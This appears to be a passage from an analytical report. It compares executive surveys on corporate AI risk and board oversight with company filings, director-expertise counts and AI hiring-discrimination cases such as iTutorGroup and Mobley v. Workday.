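Bias ranked ninth of ten in the 2022 survey, and it ranked low again in Baker McKenzie's *Global Disputes Forecast 2025* (2025). Respondents who had named AI as a risk said how much consideration they had given to eight dangers of using it. Bias and discrimination came last, at 12%, which the firm called a potential "risk gap." The chart's label, "ranked top two," probably refers to the top two answers on a scale. It can't mean that people chose two dangers each, because the shares add up to 327%.

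Other surveys found far more concern about bias. Littler found in 2026 that 45% of respondents were concerned about AI lawsuits over discrimination or bias. The law firm Shoosmiths surveyed 360 general counsel and senior in-house lawyers for its 2026 report. Of these, 87% named AI-related employment disputes and discrimination claims as their greatest concern, according to Global Legal Post's *In-house lawyers say AI-related disputes are biggest emerging litigation risk*. Shoosmiths combined discrimination with all other employment disputes, which probably explains much of the difference.

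Baker McKenzie has come closest to returning to AI oversight in a follow-on survey of 600 decision-makers in legal, risk, compliance and tax departments. Anti-Corruption Report's *Digging Deeper Into Baker McKenzie's Global Disputes Forecast* dates its publication to June and July 2026. Of those surveyed, 54% counted a lack of governance frameworks among their top AI-related concerns, rising to 59% in the US. The firm either did not ask whether they had a CAIO, a board committee or someone to override AI decisions, or has not published the answers.

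### What surveys of this kind can measure

Much of what these sponsors asked about can't be observed from outside a company. No public register lists which department checks a hiring tool for bias, and only executives can report how worried they are. Surveys are also useful for comparing groups that answered the same question at the same time. SHRM's comparison of small and large employers and Littler's comparison of legal and HR chiefs are more informative than any comparison of one sponsor's percentage with another's.

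The surveys' sponsors all sell something related to the subject, but their interests differ. Law firms such as Baker McKenzie and Littler advise companies on legal risk, so they gain when executives take AI's dangers more seriously. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and it reported that organizations with a chief AI officer earned a 10% greater return on their AI spending. EY measured companies against its own framework for responsible AI. SHRM sells training and certification to HR professionals, and its survey found that 46% of respondents wanted more information or resources on identifying bias in AI tools.

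All these surveys also rely on self-reports. An executive who says the board has an AI committee may be right, may be thinking of a technology committee that once discussed AI, or may be guessing. None of the sponsors reports checking such answers against company documents.

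## What company filings and court cases show

Public companies publish two documents that can help check the survey's findings. The proxy statement, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, describes the board and its committees. The Form 10-K, the annual report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), includes a list of risks. Companies draft both with their lawyers and choose much of the content, but neither document relies on what an executive told an interviewer.

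### Board oversight

The review of filings closest in time to the survey comes from ISS-Corporate, which sells governance data and advice to companies. It read the proxy statements that companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, filed from September 2022 to September 2023. About 15% of the companies disclosed board oversight of AI, according to Mishra's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*. In Baker McKenzie's survey, 77% of executives reported a board committee for AI.

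The real gap is wider, because ISS-Corporate's definition of oversight was generous. A company counted if it met any one of three tests:

| Test | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| The full board or a committee oversees AI, or considered it during the year | 1.6% |
| At least one director has AI expertise | 13% |
| The company has an AI ethics board or a similar body | 0.8% |

The shares add up to 15.4%, so hardly any company met more than one test. Only the first test resembles the survey's question about committees, and 1.6% of the S&P 500, or about eight companies, met it. Even among information technology companies, the share was only 3%, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog on corporate governance.

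Either the executives overstated their boards' oversight or companies had oversight that they did not disclose. The difference between the two groups of companies cannot explain much. Baker McKenzie's survey effectively left out companies without AI, but even if only half of the S&P 500 had used AI, the eight companies would be about 3% of the users.

There are good reasons to think that many companies did not disclose their oversight of AI. The SEC requires a proxy statement to discuss the board's role in overseeing risk, but companies can decide how to organize that work, and the SEC has no specific rules on disclosing AI, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026). Boards that assign AI to a committee usually choose an existing one, as Mishra notes, so an audit committee that already handles cybersecurity could take on AI without a change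 to the proxy statement. Only 35% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI anywhere in their 10-Ks in 2022, according to a Bloomberg Law count quoted by Cooley PubCo.

But if 77% of S&P 500 companies (385) had a committee overseeing AI, at least 377 of them must have failed to mention it.

Later proxy statements make the survey's result harder to believe. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, read the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of the largest US companies. Investors were already asking for clear disclosure, with 65% of US investors in a 2024 Glass Lewis survey wanting it from all companies on how their boards oversaw AI. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports that 54% of the S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI, and that 63% of those assigned it to a specific committee. So 34% of the companies disclosed a specific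 committee, less than half the share that Baker McKenzie's respondents had reported more than three years earlier.

A later survey of similar respondents also suggests that Baker McKenzie's respondents overstated their companies' oversight of AI. For *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), Morgan Stanley's sustainability institute surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies around the world with revenues above $100 million. In that survey, conducted in April 2026, just under half said their company had fully allocated responsibility for AI among its departments, senior executives and board, and another 45% said this was still in progress. In Baker McKenzie's 2022 survey, 64% reported a documented division of responsibility for AI at board level. However, the 2026 sample included smaller and foreign companies, and its respondents may have held their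 companies to a higher standard.

The most likely explanation is that some companies did not disclose their arrangements and some executives answered loosely. Citigroup's technology committee is responsible for reviewing trends, including AI, that may affect the bank's strategy, according to the 2025 proxy statement Wenger quotes. An executive at a company with such a committee could honestly report that a board committee oversaw AI, and so could one whose audit committee had heard a single presentation on the subject. The 77% is therefore a poor measure of how many boards had formally assigned AI oversight, though it may be a fair count of those where some committee had dealt with AI.

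If the executives overstated their oversight, Baker McKenzie's figures are less accurate, but its warning about a false sense of security is more convincing. Managers who wrongly believe that a board committee is overseeing AI have less reason to check it themselves.

More companies have begun to disclose board oversight of AI since then. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 US companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000, a much broader index. As of January 2026, 245 of them, or 8%, disclosed such oversight. The comparable earlier figure is 1.6%, because the earlier 15% also included companies that only had an expert director. Disclosure therefore grew fivefold, even though most of the companies in the 2026 count were smaller.

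ISS found that only 9% of the 3,048 companies had disclosed policies on AI. Among the S&P 100, 45% had disclosed a policy, but only 28% had disclosed both a policy and board oversight, according to Wenger.

### Who counts as an AI expert

Baker McKenzie's respondents reported board members with AI expertise at 41% of companies. How plausible that is depends almost entirely on who counts as an expert. ISS-Corporate used a broad definition that included directors who had worked for or sat on the board of a company in AI or a "relevant industry," or who held an AI-related job title or certificate. It still found such directors at only 13% of S&P 500 companies.

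Later counts range from almost none to most of the S&P 500. The Conference Board, a business membership organization and think tank, reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Using ISS data from June 2026, Morgan Stanley found that about a fifth of non-executive directors, who don't run the company day to day, had AI skills.

| Source | Date of data | Whom it counted | Result |
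|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra, for ISS-Corporate | September 2022–September 2023 | Directors with AI-related jobs, board seats, titles or certificates | At least one at 13% of S&P 500 companies |
| The Conference Board | 2025 | Directors with disclosed AI expertise | 2.7% of S&P 500 directors |
| ISS | January 2026 | Directors with disclosed "specialized AI skills" | At least one at 16% of 3,048 companies |
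| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | Non-executive directors with AI skills, according to ISS | At least one at 68% of S&P 500 companies |

The Conference Board's 2.7% is more likely a share of directors than of companies, though the wording leaves some doubt. If it were a share of companies, only 13 or 14 would have had an expert in 2025, but ISS-Corporate had found about 65 two years earlier. A 2.7% share of directors would be about 150 people, assuming a typical board of 11, while Morgan Stanley counted almost 700.

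The two counts from ISS data are also hard to reconcile for boards with several AI experts. The counts of companies with at least one expert could both be right if the experts were concentrated at the largest companies. Sixty-eight percent of the S&P 500 is about 340 companies, which would leave 141 of ISS's 481 among the smaller ones. But in January, ISS counted 128 companies with two or more AI-skilled directors in the five sectors where such directors were most common, and in June, 24% of the S&P 500, about 120 companies, had three or more. Either companies rewrote many directors' biographies for the 2026 annual meetings or ISS began to classify more people as skilled.

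A rush to appoint experts can't be the main reason for the high 2026 figure. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, much like directors in general. Those early joiners number more than 400, nearly one for every company in the index. Some may have learned about AI since then, but others probably already had relevant experience that nobody labeled as AI. The 41% in Baker McKenzie's survey is therefore easier to defend than the 77%, and could even be too low under a loose definition of expertise.

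### What companies tell investors about risk

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a risk in their 10-Ks rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to the Conference Board. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) puts the 2024 share at 58% and notes that the Conference Board defined AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation.

The Conference Board has published two figures for the share of big US companies reporting AI risks in public disclosures in 2025. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* gives 72%, based on filings available by August 15. The other figure, 83%, is based on data as of December. Companies whose financial years end in the summer or fall file their 10-Ks after August, which may explain the difference.

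Companies list risks for legal reasons, so comparing the 83% with Baker McKenzie's 4% does not show that executives became more worried about AI. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* explains that companies must disclose risks that reasonable investors would consider important in deciding how to invest or vote. A company that leaves out a risk may face a shareholder lawsuit if the risk materializes, whereas adding a paragraph takes almost no effort. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls drafting these lists "inherently defensive." Once competitors mention AI, a lawyer has an obvious reason to recommend doing the same.

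Unlike the survey, the lists also don't rate the level of risk. A company counts toward the 83% whether it considers AI a remote danger or a threat to its survival. In the survey, 100% of executives saw at least minimal risk, which is higher than the 83% in the filings.

Coleman Parkes asked about risk from the use of AI, while the 10-Ks also cover what other people might do with it. In 2025, 40 companies warned that AI would make cyberattacks worse, according to the Conference Board, and a company could face that risk without using AI itself.

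In the August 2025 count of company filings, 38% of companies disclosed an AI-related risk to their reputation, the most common category, and 20% disclosed a cybersecurity risk. In Baker McKenzie's 2022 survey, cybersecurity came first and reputation eighth. The Conference Board also questioned 130 executives for its April 2026 report, *From Principles to Practice*, and 58% put cybersecurity or data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, far more than chose any other risk. Executives thus gave much the same answer in 2022 and 2026, so the different order in the filings doesn't show that priorities had changed.

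Part of the reason is that almost anything that goes wrong can hurt a company's reputation. The Conference Board's reputation category includes failed AI projects, chatbots that give customers bad answers, and privacy breaches. Executives asked to name a risk may think first of the breach, while lawyers also describe the damage to reputation that follows.

### The prediction of enforcement and lawsuits

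The government enforcement and civil lawsuits that Newman predicted in 2022 followed, but there were still few prominent cases by late 2026. In May 2025, more than three years after the survey, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* described a suit as "one of the first" to challenge AI in hiring.

On May 5, 2022, five weeks after Baker McKenzie published its slides, the EEOC (2022) sued iTutorGroup, a group of three companies that hired tutors in the US to teach English online to students in China. It was the agency's first lawsuit over a company's use of AI in employment decisions, according to Claims Journal (2023). The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. HR Dive reports that one applicant was rejected immediately when she gave her real date of birth,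 then was offered an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent one.

iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, the EEOC (2023) announced, to settle claims that it had rejected more than 200 older applicants. It denied the allegations, and the settlement meant that no court ruled on them. A company with the average revenue in Baker McKenzie's survey takes in that much in about 19 minutes.

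The case is also weak evidence for the danger the firm described. Rejecting everyone above a fixed age does not require AI, and a clerk who applied the same rule by hand would have broken the same law. Algorithmic bias usually involves no explicit rule and is harder to detect.

Those harder cases usually rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, and the EEOC deleted its guidance on applying it to AI, Bloomberg Government reported. The order applied to federal agencies, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

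New York City has done little to enforce Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

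The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. An employer that ignored the law was therefore harder to catch than one that complied badly. The law's daily fines for one unaudited tool could reach about $546,000 in a year, but employers were unlikely to have to pay them. The low number of violations the city found is not evidence that employers were complying.

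*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, could still prove Newman right on a large scale. Derek Mobley alleges that AI in Workday's recruitment software discriminated against him and other applicants based on race, age and disability. He sued the vendor rather than the employers that had turned him down. The EEOC supported him when Workday moved to dismiss the case, and the court let most of it continue.

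In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which let other applicants receive notice and join. More than 15,000 had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday estimates that these classes would include millions of people.

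On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age collective. It argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, and that employers made the hiring decisions. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

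That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join a lawsuit about rejection after employers reject or ignore them. Their experiences would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages.

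Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Even a large judgment would fall first on Workday, and the 112 employers that switched on the features are not defendants. Baker McKenzie, however, asked respondents about risks to their own companies, most of which presumably buy such software rather than sell it.
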